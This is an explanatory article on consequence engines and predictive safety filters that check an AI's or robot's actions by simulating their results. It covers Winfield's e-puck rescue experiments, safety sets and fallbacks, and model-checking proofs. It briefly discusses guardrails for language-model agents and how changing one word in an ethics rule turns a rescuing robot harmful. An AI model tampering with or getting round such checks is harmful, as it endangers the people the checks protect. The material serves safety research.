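# Consequence engines and world-model safety shields: checking an AI's actions by predicting their results

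## Checking an action by predicting what it will do

A consequence engine is a simulator that runs inside a robot and predicts how each possible next action would affect the robot and people nearby, so that the robot can rule out harmful actions before it moves. In *Robots with Internal Models*, the roboticist Alan Winfield (2014) proposed the design as a way to make robots that stay safe in surroundings their designers never saw. Winfield's laboratory in Bristol then ran it on e-pucks, small wheeled research robots.

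Three other lines of work take a similar approach. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, a shield blocks or replaces actions that could lead to a violation of a formal safety rule. The shield is computed from that rule and a model. In control engineering, a predictive safety filter accepts an action only if it can compute a safe way to continue afterward. Guaranteed safe AI is a set of proposals for far more capable systems. A verifier would have to show, with a proof or a bound, that the system meets a precise statement of what is acceptable, relative to a model of the world.

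Success with small robots and textbook control problems does not show that the method will work for advanced AI. A robot in a small arena has only a few possible moves and a few objects to track, and everyone agrees that it should not fall into a hole. Outside the arena, the model that predicts results is more likely to be wrong, a cautious check may block so much that the machine is useless, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Researchers are already trying this kind of check on language-model agents, programs that carry out long tasks by taking one action after another on a computer or in a simulated home. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested how well such agents use predictions of harm.

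### One action, five parts

Suppose a care robot is carrying a cup of tea across a sitting room at 0.8 metres per second. A man in an armchair starts to get up, and in a moment he will be standing in the robot's path, one metre ahead. Furniture on both sides prevents the robot from swerving.

The proposer suggests the next action. Here it is a route planner, which suggests going straight for another half-second. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues allow the proposer to be a hand-designed controller, a learned one or a person, for example someone with a joystick. Much of the plan's appeal is that nobody has to understand how the proposer chose an action in order to check it.

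The world model predicts how the world will respond. It takes the current state (where the robot, the man and the chair are, and how fast each is moving) together with an action, and returns the next state. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, write this as

next state = *f*(state, action, disturbance),

where the disturbance stands for whatever the model cannot foresee, such as wind, motor wear or plain modelling error. Some world models are simulators that engineers write from the laws of physics. Others are learned from data, and may predict only a compressed description of the scene. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that the difference matters for trust: a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises.

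A predicted state is only a list of positions and speeds, so the plan also needs an evaluation rule that marks some outcomes as unacceptable. For the care robot, the rule might be "the robot never touches the man while it is moving". In *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (Robohub, 2014), Winfield wrote that "bad" can mean unsafe, unethical or not allowed under an industry standard, depending on what the robot is for.

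If the proposed action fails the rule, the system has to intervene. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to do this. One is to leave the proposer alone until the last moment and then switch to a prepared safe action. This interferes least in principle, but the motion becomes jerky if the proposer keeps proposing actions that lead toward the danger. The other is to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the passing action closest to the proposed one, which gives smoother corrections.

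The fifth part is the fallback, the action or policy that takes over after a refusal. For the care robot, the fallback is to brake and stand still.

Control engineers call the system around the proposer a safety filter, which Wang and colleagues divide into a fallback, a monitor and an intervention scheme. Their monitor includes both the world model and the evaluation rule, which are worth distinguishing because they fail in different ways. For example, the world model can predict the man's movements perfectly even if the evaluation rule doesn't take his hot tea into account.

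### Safe actions and safe states

If the robot can brake at 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 0.8² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.64 metres to stop from 0.8 metres per second.

A naive check of the planner's suggestion predicts that the robot will travel 0.4 metres in half a second, leaving a gap of 0.6 metres. The action passes because there is no contact. But the robot then needs 0.64 metres to stop, so it will hit the man at about 0.2 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can. If it had braked at once, it would have stopped 0.36 metres away from him.

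An action can do no harm while it lasts but still lead to a state from which harm is unavoidable. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not crashed but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Wabersich and colleagues describe a car whose steering is wrong for a fraction of a second. The car is still on the road but may already be unable to stay on it.

The remedy is to check whether an action leads to a state in a safe set. A safe set contains no failures, and from every state in it, the system has some way to stay in the set forever. Once the safe set is known, the filter only needs to look one step ahead. In the sitting room, the gap in metres must be at least the square of the speed in metres per second, because twice the braking rate equals one. The planner's suggestion would leave a gap of 0.6 metres at a speed of 0.8 metres per second, whose square is 0.64,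 so the filter refuses it.

A filter that picks the closest passing action would brake at only a tenth of full strength for the half-second, which keeps the robot just inside the safe set. After that the robot has to brake at almost full strength, and it stops about half a centimetre from the man's knees. This satisfies the rule as written, though the man might not find it acceptable.

Finding some safe set is usually easy. In a room where nothing else moves, the states where the robot stands still without touching anything form a safe set, and a robot that never moves will never leave it. Hsu and colleagues note that such a robot may not satisfy some customers. It is harder to find a set large enough to be useful, ideally the largest possible, because each safe state left out can lead to a false refusal, which means rejecting an action that would have been safe.

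### How far ahead to look, and what to fall back on

Often nobody can compute the safe set in advance, so the machine has to simulate forward instead. Winfield described a dilemma for robots in choosing the horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. If the horizon is too short, the simulation stops before it reaches the hazard, and if it is too long, the computation slows the robot down. Winfield left the right setting as an open question. In the sitting room, a half-second horizon is too short, as the arithmetic showed. To predict the problem, the model has to simulate the half-second and then the 1.6 seconds the robot needs to stop.

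No prediction horizon covers all future time, but the simulation can stop once it reaches a state that the fallback can hold indefinitely. To check the planner's suggestion, the simulation has the robot continue for half a second and then brake to a halt, and tests whether it stays clear throughout. The robot would travel 0.4 metres before braking and 0.64 metres while braking, a total of 1.04 metres. Only one metre is available, so the suggestion fails. The fallback is therefore part of the check as well as the action taken after a refusal.

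It also has to be a good fallback, and stopping is not always one. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a fallback executed naively can create new hazards. One of its examples is a drone at zero altitude and zero velocity, which stays safe by doing nothing. A drone at fifty metres has to land before doing nothing is safe. For automated vehicles, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes fallbacks that bring the car to a "minimal-risk condition" within a finite time and satisfy the safety constraints on the way there. Stopping can also be unsafe for a care robot that is holding the man's arm while he stands, because he may fall if it freezes or lets go.

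The check can also fail or finish too late, because it is itself a computation. *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: up-to-date state estimates, corrective actions the machine can physically perform, and a fallback for when the optimisation finds no solution.

### One future or many

The man has done what the model predicted so far, but he may sit down again, or lose his balance and lurch forward. A simulator that plays out only one future doesn't check the action against the others.

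Hsu and colleagues distinguish two better kinds of check. A robust check requires that no failure occur under any disturbance within stated limits. A probabilistic check requires that the chance of never failing be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ chosen in advance, so it permits occasional failures even when the model is entirely correct. They consider the probabilistic check reasonable for a robot vacuum cleaner but are much warier of it for cars, because the worst events on the road are rare and a statistical assessment can miss them.

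The robust version can make the robot too cautious. If the man might lurch up to 40 centimetres toward the robot, the usable gap shrinks from 1 metre to 0.6, and the robot should have slowed to about 0.77 metres per second before the planner suggested anything. If the check allows for enough possible lurches, the robot will never leave the kitchen. Roboticists call this the "freezing robot" problem, and Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that abandoned merges into moderate traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Either way, the guarantee covers only the disturbances somebody thought to include.

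### Vetoing and ranking

A system can use predictions to veto actions or to rank them. Winfield's consequence engine mainly vetoes. It passes the controller a list of every action it has found safe, and the controller picks the one that best serves the task. Ranking means scoring each action and choosing the one with the highest score. This requires a common scale for outcomes as different as bruising someone and bringing their tea late, while a veto requires only a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes.

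A yes-or-no verdict doesn't help the controller choose when every action is judged unsafe. Winfield replaces the verdict with a degree of danger and offers the controller the least unsafe options. The veto therefore becomes a ranking in the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. A ranking and a veto can also be used together. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a learned ranking to order the candidate actions and puts a separate shield, with a sequence of fallbacks, underneath it.

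A weaker option for language-model agents is to treat the prediction as advice. Zhao and colleagues distinguish systems that show the agent a forecast it can ignore from systems that block the agent from acting until it proposes an action that passes. Only the blocking kind is a filter in the sense used here.

### Where the idea came from

The psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that thinking is a kind of modelling. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. People design bridges this way instead of building one and sending a train over it to see if it holds. Craik thought a model could work without looking like the thing it represented. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor was a set of pulleys on levers, and it worked because it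 combined oscillations much as the tide does.

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) placed the same ability in a "Tower of Generate-and-Test". Darwinian creatures are on the ground floor, and only natural selection can improve their designs. Skinnerian creatures, one floor up, learn by trying things, which works well unless an early error kills them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options before acting. They are named after Karl Popper, who said this "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2018) explains that these creatures do not have to perform the behaviour they are testing. Dennett added that this selection is worthless unless the creature's internal model contains a lot of information about the outside world, a condition that matters for every system described so far.

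A more practical predecessor is the "ethical governor", which Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed for armed military robots and named after James Watt's steam engine governor. It sat between the robot's controller and its actuators and compared each proposed use of lethal force with prohibitions and obligations drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If a prohibition applied, or if no obligation required force, it suppressed the action. Most of this process checked the present situation, but a later step predicted the damage from different weapons and firing positions and looked for the option that would cause the least.

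The evidence supports only some of the apparent lines of influence between these approaches. Winfield cites Dennett and calls the e-puck with its engine an artificial Popperian creature, so that link is real. Winfield also describes the engine as a "safety governor", but the 2014 chapter's bibliography does not include Arkin. Safety filters have a separate origin in Nagumo's theorem of 1942, which describes when a moving system can never leave a given set of states. Hsu and colleagues complain that the field is fragmented and that people occasionally reinvent a neighbour's ideas. Two groups working on collision avoidance may well arrive at the same five parts without having read each other's work. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) does borrow deliberately, applying the control engineers' fallback, monitor and intervention scheme to the outputs that an AI system gives to people.

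### When the model is wrong

The central weakness, which Craik saw at the start, is that any working model is an analogy. Because it differs from the real process, it is "bound somewhere to break down". Most of these differences are harmless, such as the care robot's model having the carpet the wrong colour. Model misspecification is a mismatch that changes the predictions that matter, such as leaving out the man's walking stick. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a robot approaching an obstacle that has dropped out of view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path and the planner may choose it. By the time the obstacle reappears, the robot may have no room to stop.

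Winfield attributes wrong verdicts to poor perception, a simulation that is too crude, or a horizon that is too short. He argues that adding the engine still cannot make the robot less safe. Wrongly refusing a safe action only makes the robot more cautious than it needs to be, and a robot without the engine would have taken any unsafe action that the engine wrongly approves.

However, the two errors can occur together, and the engine can then cause a collision that the planner alone would have avoided. In a wider room, the care robot's planner would steer left around the man and miss him. But the engine's model still includes a table on the left that somebody removed that morning, so the engine rejects the left turn. It also misjudges how far the man will step, so it approves going straight on. The planner takes the only remaining option, and the robot hits him.

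## How the consequence engine works, and the rescue experiments

Winfield had been thinking about robots with internal simulators for a couple of years before getting the chance to test one. As Winfield recounted on Robohub, Christian Blum, a visiting PhD student from Berlin, got a consequence engine running on an e-puck in the first half of 2014. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) then gave the robot the harder task of protecting not just itself but other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole.

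### From the tracker to the controller

Each cycle of the engine starts with the object tracker-localiser, which finds the positions of the robot and everything around it. It also gives the speed and direction of anything that moves. The simulator starts from these measurements, so the simulated scene matches the real one at that moment.

The simulator contains a world model, models of the robot and of any other agents, and a copy of the robot's own controller. Because of the copy, the simulated robot reacts to a simulated wall as the real robot would to a real one. The engine loads the current scene, simulates one possible action for a fixed time and records the outcome. Then it resets the scene and tries the next action. Winfield contrasts this simulator with the internal models that control engineers have long used, which typically describe the machine and treat everything outside it as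 a disturbance. A consequence engine also simulates the surroundings, including what other agents will do.

Next, the action evaluator gives the robot and each other agent their own danger score for each predicted outcome, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A separate layer, the safety/ethical logic, applies a rule to those scores, so an engineer can change the rule without changing the physics simulation.

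The engine tests every action before it sends any results to the controller's action selection. Winfield (2015), in *From robot swarms to ethical robots*, drew the simplest version with a list of four possible actions as input and a list of two safe ones as output.

The consequence engine runs alongside the robot's controller. The e-puck carries out its current action in steps of a tenth of a second, whether or not the engine has finished its cycle. Without the engine, the robot would still drive and avoid obstacles, but it would no longer test actions in advance. Winfield and colleagues describe the engine as moderating the controller's choices.

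### Why the robot chooses to collide

Suppose a robot and a human are both heading for a hole. The robot has four possible actions, and Winfield and colleagues score them like this:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
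| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot is safe, human falls in |

If the robot were alone, only the first column of scores would matter. The engine would pass on "ahead left" and "stand still".

With a human present, the rule has two branches. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine passes on the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it passes on the action or actions least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the engine follows the second branch and passes on "ahead right", which has the lowest score. The robot drives into the human's path because a low-speed bump is less dangerous than a fall.

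Winfield stressed on Robohub that the engine only rules out what the robot should not do. But when it rules out three of the four actions in an emergency, the controller has only one left, so the veto effectively determines what the robot does.

Winfield and colleagues note that the rule closely resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. They don't claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical. But the inaction clause goes beyond ordinary collision avoidance, and it depends on simulating other agents. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the engine can detect indirect harm, such as failing to intercept a person who is walking into danger.

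Under this rule, any difference between the human's scores outweighs everything in the robot's column, so the robot would destroy itself to reduce the danger to the human from 10 to 9. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) also describes "ahead right" as having the lowest combined score, but choosing the lowest combined score is a different rule. The combined scores are 10, 20, 8 and 10, so both rules pick the same action here. But if a collision scored 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and a robot that minimised the total would let the human fall, while one following the original rule would still intervene.

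"Equally safe" also covers the case where the human is in equal danger under every action. If the simulator predicts that the human will fall whatever the robot does, all the human's scores are 10, and the robot goes back to looking after itself. This is reasonable if the prediction is right, but if it is too pessimistic, the robot doesn't attempt a rescue it could have managed.

### Thirty actions every half-second

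The table has four actions because Winfield and colleagues tailored them to the example. The number that a real robot can test depends on how fast its simulator runs. Their engine completed two cycles a second, so it had half a second for each. Their simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time:

0.5 seconds × 600 = 300 seconds of simulated time per cycle.

They chose to look 10 seconds ahead for each action, so 300 seconds of simulation was enough for 30 actions. They left the engine's other work out of this calculation because it took negligible time.

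In ten seconds, the e-pucks acting as proxy humans moved 70 centimetres, and the e-puck with the engine could move at most a metre. (Winfield and colleagues also list a top speed of 1 metre per second, but their distances imply a tenth of that.) Because the simulation covers only the next 70 centimetres of a proxy human's path, the engine can't detect the danger until the proxy human is that close to it.

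If the robot had looked 20 seconds ahead, it could have tested only 15 actions in the same computing time. A more detailed simulator would have needed far more computing time. Winfield's 2014 chapter mentions ECCE-Robot, a humanoid with a body modelled on human anatomy, whose simulation ran on a workstation at about a quarter of real-time speed. At that speed, half a second of computing predicts only an eighth of a second ahead. Looking ten seconds ahead for a single action would take forty seconds, and the human would have fallen into the hole half a minute before the simulation finished.

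Winfield and colleagues took their thirty actions from a 6 by 5 grid of points covering one square metre around the hole and the goal. Each action was to drive to one of these points, some of which were inside the hole. The whole arena was almost four times as large, and a grid over all of it would have exceeded the budget.

### How the built version scored its actions

Writing a table by hand for thirty actions in every possible situation would be tedious, so the built version calculated the scores. It used potential functions, which assign a number to every position in the arena, like heights on a map. One function drew the robot toward its goal. A stronger one drew it toward any robot that the simulation showed to be in danger, and was zero otherwise. The software added the functions and took the total at each grid point. The safety/ethical logic then accounted for the predicted danger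 to every robot.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, describe each action's score as a weighted sum. The score depended on how close the action took the robot to the goal, whether it endangered the robot, whether it left a human in danger, and how close it took the robot to the humans. The robot took the action with the highest score.

This method ranks actions, whereas the rule in the previous example excludes some of them. A ranking can act like a veto if the weights are far enough apart, and Dennis and colleagues confirm that the Bristol team chose its weights for that effect. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that reaching the goal earns 1 point and leaving a human in danger loses 100. An action that reaches the goal while the human falls in scores −99, and a detour that saves the human without getting nearer the goal scores 0, so the robot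 takes the detour. If leaving a human in danger lost only half a point, the robot would carry on to its goal with a score of 0.5.

The built version also left out part of the moral problem in the table. Winfield and colleagues added no penalty for getting too close to another robot, because the e-pucks' infrared sensors already prevented collisions. In the 2025 talk, Winfield explained that the score of 4 really stood for "simple obstacle avoidance, so no collision at all". The robot spent extra time on a longer route to save the proxy human, but the experiments are much weaker evidence that it would risk damage to itself.

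### The robot alone, and with one human to save

The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. Winfield and colleagues called the robot with the consequence engine "A", after Asimov. The proxy humans were e-pucks without a consequence engine. They drove straight ahead and swerved when their infrared sensors detected an obstacle, but they couldn't detect the hole.

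Robot A first ran alone. The team placed its start and goal so that, guided only by the goal, it would have driven straight into the hole. The engine penalised every action that ended in the hole, and A went around it in every run.

Then they added a proxy human, H, pointed directly at the hole. A rescued H in every run. In one typical run, A set off toward its goal as before. About four seconds in, the engine predicted that H would fall, and A turned to intercept it. The two robots met at 5.6 seconds, and H's own avoidance behaviour turned it away from the hole. A then went back to its original route and reached its goal at 14.8 seconds.

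These rescues succeeded even though the engine's model of H was wrong. The engine predicted that H would keep going in a straight line at its current speed, but real e-pucks wander a little. Every half-second, the engine replaced its old predictions with new ones that started from H's measured position. As A got closer, there was less time for an error to build up, so the interception became more accurate. The rescue also depended on H's final swerve, which was another departure from the straight line. If H had been programmed to ignore obstacles, A would have needed to push it.

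### Two humans to save

Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the team started writing the paper at this point but felt that it needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". So they added a second proxy human, H2. Both started at the same distance from the hole and pointed toward it.

Over 33 runs, A rescued one of the two proxy humans 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. It saved at least one in 58% of runs, and 22 of the 66 proxy humans overall, or a third.

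Winfield and colleagues were surprised that A did this well, since they had set up a tie. If A goes to H, the outcomes are 4 for H and 10 for H2, and if it goes to H2, they are reversed. Adding up the harm to humans, as Dennis and colleagues do in their later formal version of the rule, gives 14 either way. Only chance broke the tie, because the robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment. The engine therefore sometimes predicted danger for one proxy human a cycle earlier than for the other, which gave A a head start on one rescue and occasionally left it time for the other.

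The 14 complete failures are more worrying, because A clearly had time to save one of the proxy humans. When the team watched the videos, they found that A was dithering. It would start toward one, turn toward the other almost immediately, and reach neither in time.

This happens because the engine decides again every half-second and has no memory of its last decision. The scores don't account for A already being on its way to H. While the two options are nearly tied, a small change in the measured positions is enough to turn the robot around. In one failed run, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and had missed its chance by 10.5 seconds, which is enough time for nine or ten new decisions. Even if A could turn instantly, half a second spent driving the wrong way would take another half-second to undo, and meanwhile each proxy human gets 7 centimetres closer to the hole.

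Constantly restarting the prediction from the latest measurements made the single rescue reliable, but it also caused many of the double rescues to fail. Restarting helps correct the prediction, but the robot also needs something that makes it finish a rescue it has started. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, calls the robot "pathologically indecisive" and reports that humanoid NAO robots running the same test changed targets in three of five trials.

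The team deliberately didn't program a tie-break, because they thought ethicists should decide whom a robot saves and wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. This is a good reason to leave out a rule like "save the child first", but a much weaker one for not making the robot stick to a choice. A robot that tossed a coin and then stuck with the result would favour nobody, and since A had time to reach one proxy human, it would probably have saved at least one in nearly every run. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed out that Asimov had already described this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where robots choose at random when two harms are exactly equal and then carry on without hesitation.

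Commitment also has risks. If H turned away from the hole by itself, a robot that kept trying to save H would waste time that H2 needed. A sensible design would let the robot switch only when the other option became clearly better. Someone has to choose how much better, which is partly an engineering question and partly an ethical one.

### What the laboratory supplied

The e-puck did less of this work than the phrase "a simulator inside a robot" suggests. Winfield and colleagues are open about what they provided from outside:

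- A Vicon motion-capture system tracked the robots by reflective spheres on their yellow "hats", so A didn't have to find the proxy humans with its own sensors.
- The hole was a set of coordinates that the team gave to A. They had also programmed the world model in advance, so A couldn't have responded if the arena had changed.
- Stage needed more computing power than the e-puck had, so it ran on a laptop connected by WiFi. The rest of the engine and the action selection ran there too.
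- The humans were robots that moved at 7 centimetres per second, in nearly straight lines, and always swerved when something got in their way.

Winfield argued on Robohub that the simulator was still "logically" inside the robot, which seems fair for a proof of principle, since a better e-puck could carry a better computer. The other items matter more. Winfield's chapter presented the engine as a way to avoid listing every hazard in advance, because the robot would model hazards as it met them. The experiment had only one hazard, and the team had listed it in advance. The motion capture also removed most of the perception errors that Winfield had named as a cause of wrong verdicts. The trials show that the engine can choose well in real time if something else identifies what is around it.

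The timing also wouldn't suit real people. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 70 centimetres in half a second, which is one cycle of the engine. A proxy human would take the engine's whole ten-second horizon to cover the same distance.

### Later robots with consequence engines

Winfield's group later used the engine for other tasks, including getting a robot down a corridor full of moving robots. In a related experiment, two robots with engines approached each other head-on, each predicting that the other would keep going straight. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the other, both turned into the same space at the same moment and kept blocking each other, as people sometimes do on a pavement. Each robot's prediction was wrong because a model that treats others as moving objects becomes less accurate when they are also predicting and changing course.

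Another robot used simulation to work out what a second robot was trying to do. If the second robot took a detour when it could have driven straight to its goal, the watching robot treated the detour as intentional and copied it. If an obstacle had forced the detour, the watching robot went straight to the goal instead. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) extends the engine to storytelling. One robot simulates an action and describes it aloud without performing it, and a similar robot runs the description through its own simulator.

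The closest successor to the rescue experiments came from a different laboratory. In *Guessing human intentions to avoid dangerous situations in caregiving robots*, Zapata, Pérez and colleagues (2024) built a robot that finds people and obstacles with its own camera and laser scanner. It is meant to stop a person from tripping over something they haven't seen, such as a ball on the way to the couch.

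The robot treats every object in a person's field of view as a possible destination. For each one, it plans the route the person would take if they knew only about the objects they can see. Then it simulates them walking that route in the full scene, including the ball. If they hit the ball, the robot looks for a way to prevent the collision. Its only action is to drive to an object, so it simulates itself beside each visible object in turn and runs the person's walk again. If the person no longer hits the ball, the robot drives to that object to get in their way, as A does.

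In 167 valid simulated runs, the robot missed no dangers and gave false alarms in about 20% of runs. Because that percentage includes runs with a real danger, it understates the false alarm rate in harmless runs. The published figures imply roughly 54 real dangers and 34 false alarms, so the robot raised an alarm in about 30% of harmless runs, and nearly four in ten of its alarms were false. Zapata and colleagues attribute most of the false alarms to crude shapes in the simulator and noise in the laser measurements, problems that the Bristol motion capture had largely avoided.

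The record of no missed dangers leaves out another 13 runs, which Zapata and colleagues discarded because the robot detected no intention at all. A care robot in someone's home would have to handle such cases. When the robot did detect a collision, it found a helpful action only about 85% of the time. Finding one took three-quarters of a second on average, during which the simulated person walked about 37 centimetres.

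Zapata and colleagues also tested the robot with people. Six steered a simulated person with a joystick, using a view that hid the ball, and all six avoided the ball once the robot appeared. Five more walked across a real room while reading, with a backpack on the floor in front of them. The robot moved to the backpack in all five trials and nobody tripped, though some were startled. These trials give better evidence of how people react than e-puck experiments can, but the experimenters had told the walkers to ignore the backpack, and five walks provide little evidence about the robot's reliability. The robot also has no way to handle two people in danger at once, a problem Zapata and colleagues leave to future work on robot ethics.

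### Winfield's second thoughts

Until 2014, Winfield thought that an ethical robot was impossible. In the 2025 talk, Winfield traced the change of mind to a simple case, in which someone who isn't looking is about to step into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by who intervenes has to be kind and able to predict what will happen next, and robot simulators could already make such predictions. Winfield still believes that the e-puck was the first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot. But in 2025 there were no ethical robots in real-world use, and Winfield didn't expect any for some years.

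The talk's title adds that we probably shouldn't build them. Winfield had given a reason years earlier in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*. He argued that the risk of unscrupulous people tampering with a robot's ethics may be too great for safety-critical machines such as driverless cars. He and the roboticist Dieter Vanderelst had found it surprisingly easy to turn an ethical robot into a deceptive or aggressive one. In the hole example, changing one word in the rule's second branch, so that "least dangerous" became "most dangerous", would make the engine cross out "ahead right" and leave the other three actions, all of which let the human fall.

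## What model checking proved about the consequence engine

A mistake like swapping "least" for "most" would show up in the first trial, because the proxy human would fall in. A subtler mistake might matter only for a combination of predictions that never comes up in 33 runs. To rule out such mistakes, Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine in a form that a computer could check exhaustively.

Their method, model checking, works through every run a program could have, whereas a test runs the program once and looks at the result. Wherever a run could go more than one way, the checker follows one branch to its end, then goes back and follows the others. If a stated property fails on any branch, the checker reports that branch. If the property holds on every branch, the checker has proved it for that program and the given inputs.

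*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) gives the simple example of a robot searching an area for a person. The property to be checked is that the robot never believes it can leave unless it also believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty. A belief here is an entry in the program's store of facts, and it may be false. Whenever the robot checks what it can see, the model checker tries both possible results, "a human" and "no human", so there is no need to model where the person really is.

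### The engine as a formal object

Dennis and colleagues write the engine as a list of eight items. Two are names, for the engine and for the robot it serves. The other six are:

- ξ, the environment, which includes the world model
- *A*, the actions currently available
- *An*, the same actions with their predicted outcomes attached
- *SA*, the actions that survive the filter
- *EP*, a precedence order over the actors, such as humans first and robots second
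- *f*<sub>ES</sub>, a severity map that turns each outcome into a number

The engine runs two rules. The first calls the world model once for each action and stores the answers as pairs such as ⟨human, hole⟩. The second is the precedence filter. It takes the first actor in the order, adds up the severity of everything predicted to happen to that actor under each action, and keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

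keep *a* if Σ *f*<sub>ES</sub>(outcomes for this actor under *a*) ≤ the same sum for every other action.

Then it does the same for the next actor, using only the actions that are left.

Suppose that humans come first, a fall scores 10, a collision scores 4, and the robot has these four actions:

| Action | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the goal | Falls: 10 | Safe: 0 |
| Stand still | Falls: 10 | Safe: 0 |
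| Block the human from the side | Collides: 4 | Collides: 4 |
| Block the human at the hole's edge | Collides: 4 | Collides and falls: 4 + 10 = 14 |

For the human, the lowest total is 4, so the filter keeps only the two blocking actions. For the robot, the totals for those two actions are 4 and 14, so the filter keeps the block from the side. If several actions had been left, the robot would have taken the one that brought it closest to its goal.

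Winfield's original rule would have passed both blocking actions, because it only looks for the least dangerous outcome for the human. The filter also protects the robot when doing so doesn't put the human in more danger. If someone reversed the precedence order, the filter would use the robot's scores first and eliminate both blocking actions. The two remaining actions would have the same score for the human, who would fall even though the software was working as designed.

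The filter treats all humans as one group, which is why it needs a sum. An early version used the worst outcome in the group instead. If two humans were in danger and the robot could save only one, the worst outcome was a fall either way, so the engine scored saving one the same as saving neither. The project's open lab notebook, Verifiable Autonomy's *Developing an Ethical Consequence Engine* (2014), records the switch to totals. With the scores above, though, three collisions total 12, so the engine would let one person fall rather than bump into three. The case study had only two humans, so this problem couldn't arise there.

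### Two humans on a grid

A real arena has infinitely many positions, but a model checker of this kind can handle only a finite number. Dennis and colleagues therefore replaced the arena with a 5-by-5 grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step, the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving toward the hole.

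The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It couldn't prove that no human ever falls, because in some branches human 2 does. In those branches, human 2 is one step from the hole and the robot is on the other side of it. The robot can only move in a straight line, so it would fall in before it reached human 2.

Dennis and colleagues then added a condition and proved that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to that human, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen. In a later talk, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, Dennis (2023) stated the condition more carefully, saying that the robot must always be able to find a safe path when it believes the human is in danger.

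They proved this for each human separately, even though the robot can reach only one of them if both step toward the hole at once. This is possible because, whenever both did so on the grid, the hole lay between the robot and human 2. The robot then had no safe path to human 2, so the theorem's condition wasn't met and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The proof therefore doesn't cover the dilemma that made the e-puck dither.

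The robot's own first move puts it in this position. The engine can't detect any danger until the humans start moving, so the robot heads for the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole is then between it and human 2. The engine allows the move because nobody falls during it. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares.

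### A probability that seems to be upside down

Dennis and colleagues also exported the grid to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. They report that human 1 never falls and that human 2 falls with probability 0.71875.

This second figure is probably the chance that human 2 survives. In the notebook, Dennis's PRISM query for human 1 begins with F, so it computes the chance that something eventually happens. The query for human 2 begins with G and contains a "not", and PRISM's *The P operator* defines G as requiring a condition to hold at every state along the path. The result, 0.71875, is therefore the chance that human 2 is *never* in the hole, which makes the chance of a fall 0.28125, or 9 in 32.

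Verifiable Autonomy also ran these queries before and after the switch from worst outcomes to totals. This one-line change in how the engine adds up harm cut human 1's chance of falling from 0.125 to 0 and left human 2's unchanged. A designer can use a model checker in this way to see how a small change to the engine affects each person's risk.

Neither version of the figure matches the physical trials, in which both proxy humans often fell. Dennis and colleagues blame the mismatch on the crude grid. Its humans move at random, while the proxy humans drove steadily toward the hole. The grid robot can also get anywhere in a single step, so it can't dither on the way. The grid's probabilities are therefore of little use for predicting how e-pucks behave.

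### Checking every combination of predictions

For the other main result, Dennis and colleagues removed the grid and checked the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>4</sub>, and the checker supplied the predictions in place of a simulator. The prediction for each action could be any subset of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human collides, the robot collides. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible predictions for each action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for all four. According to the notebook, checking one property took almost two hours.

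Model checking proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. It also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the robot in the hole only if it predicts that each alternative would put the robot in the hole too, put the human in the hole, or involve the human in a collision.

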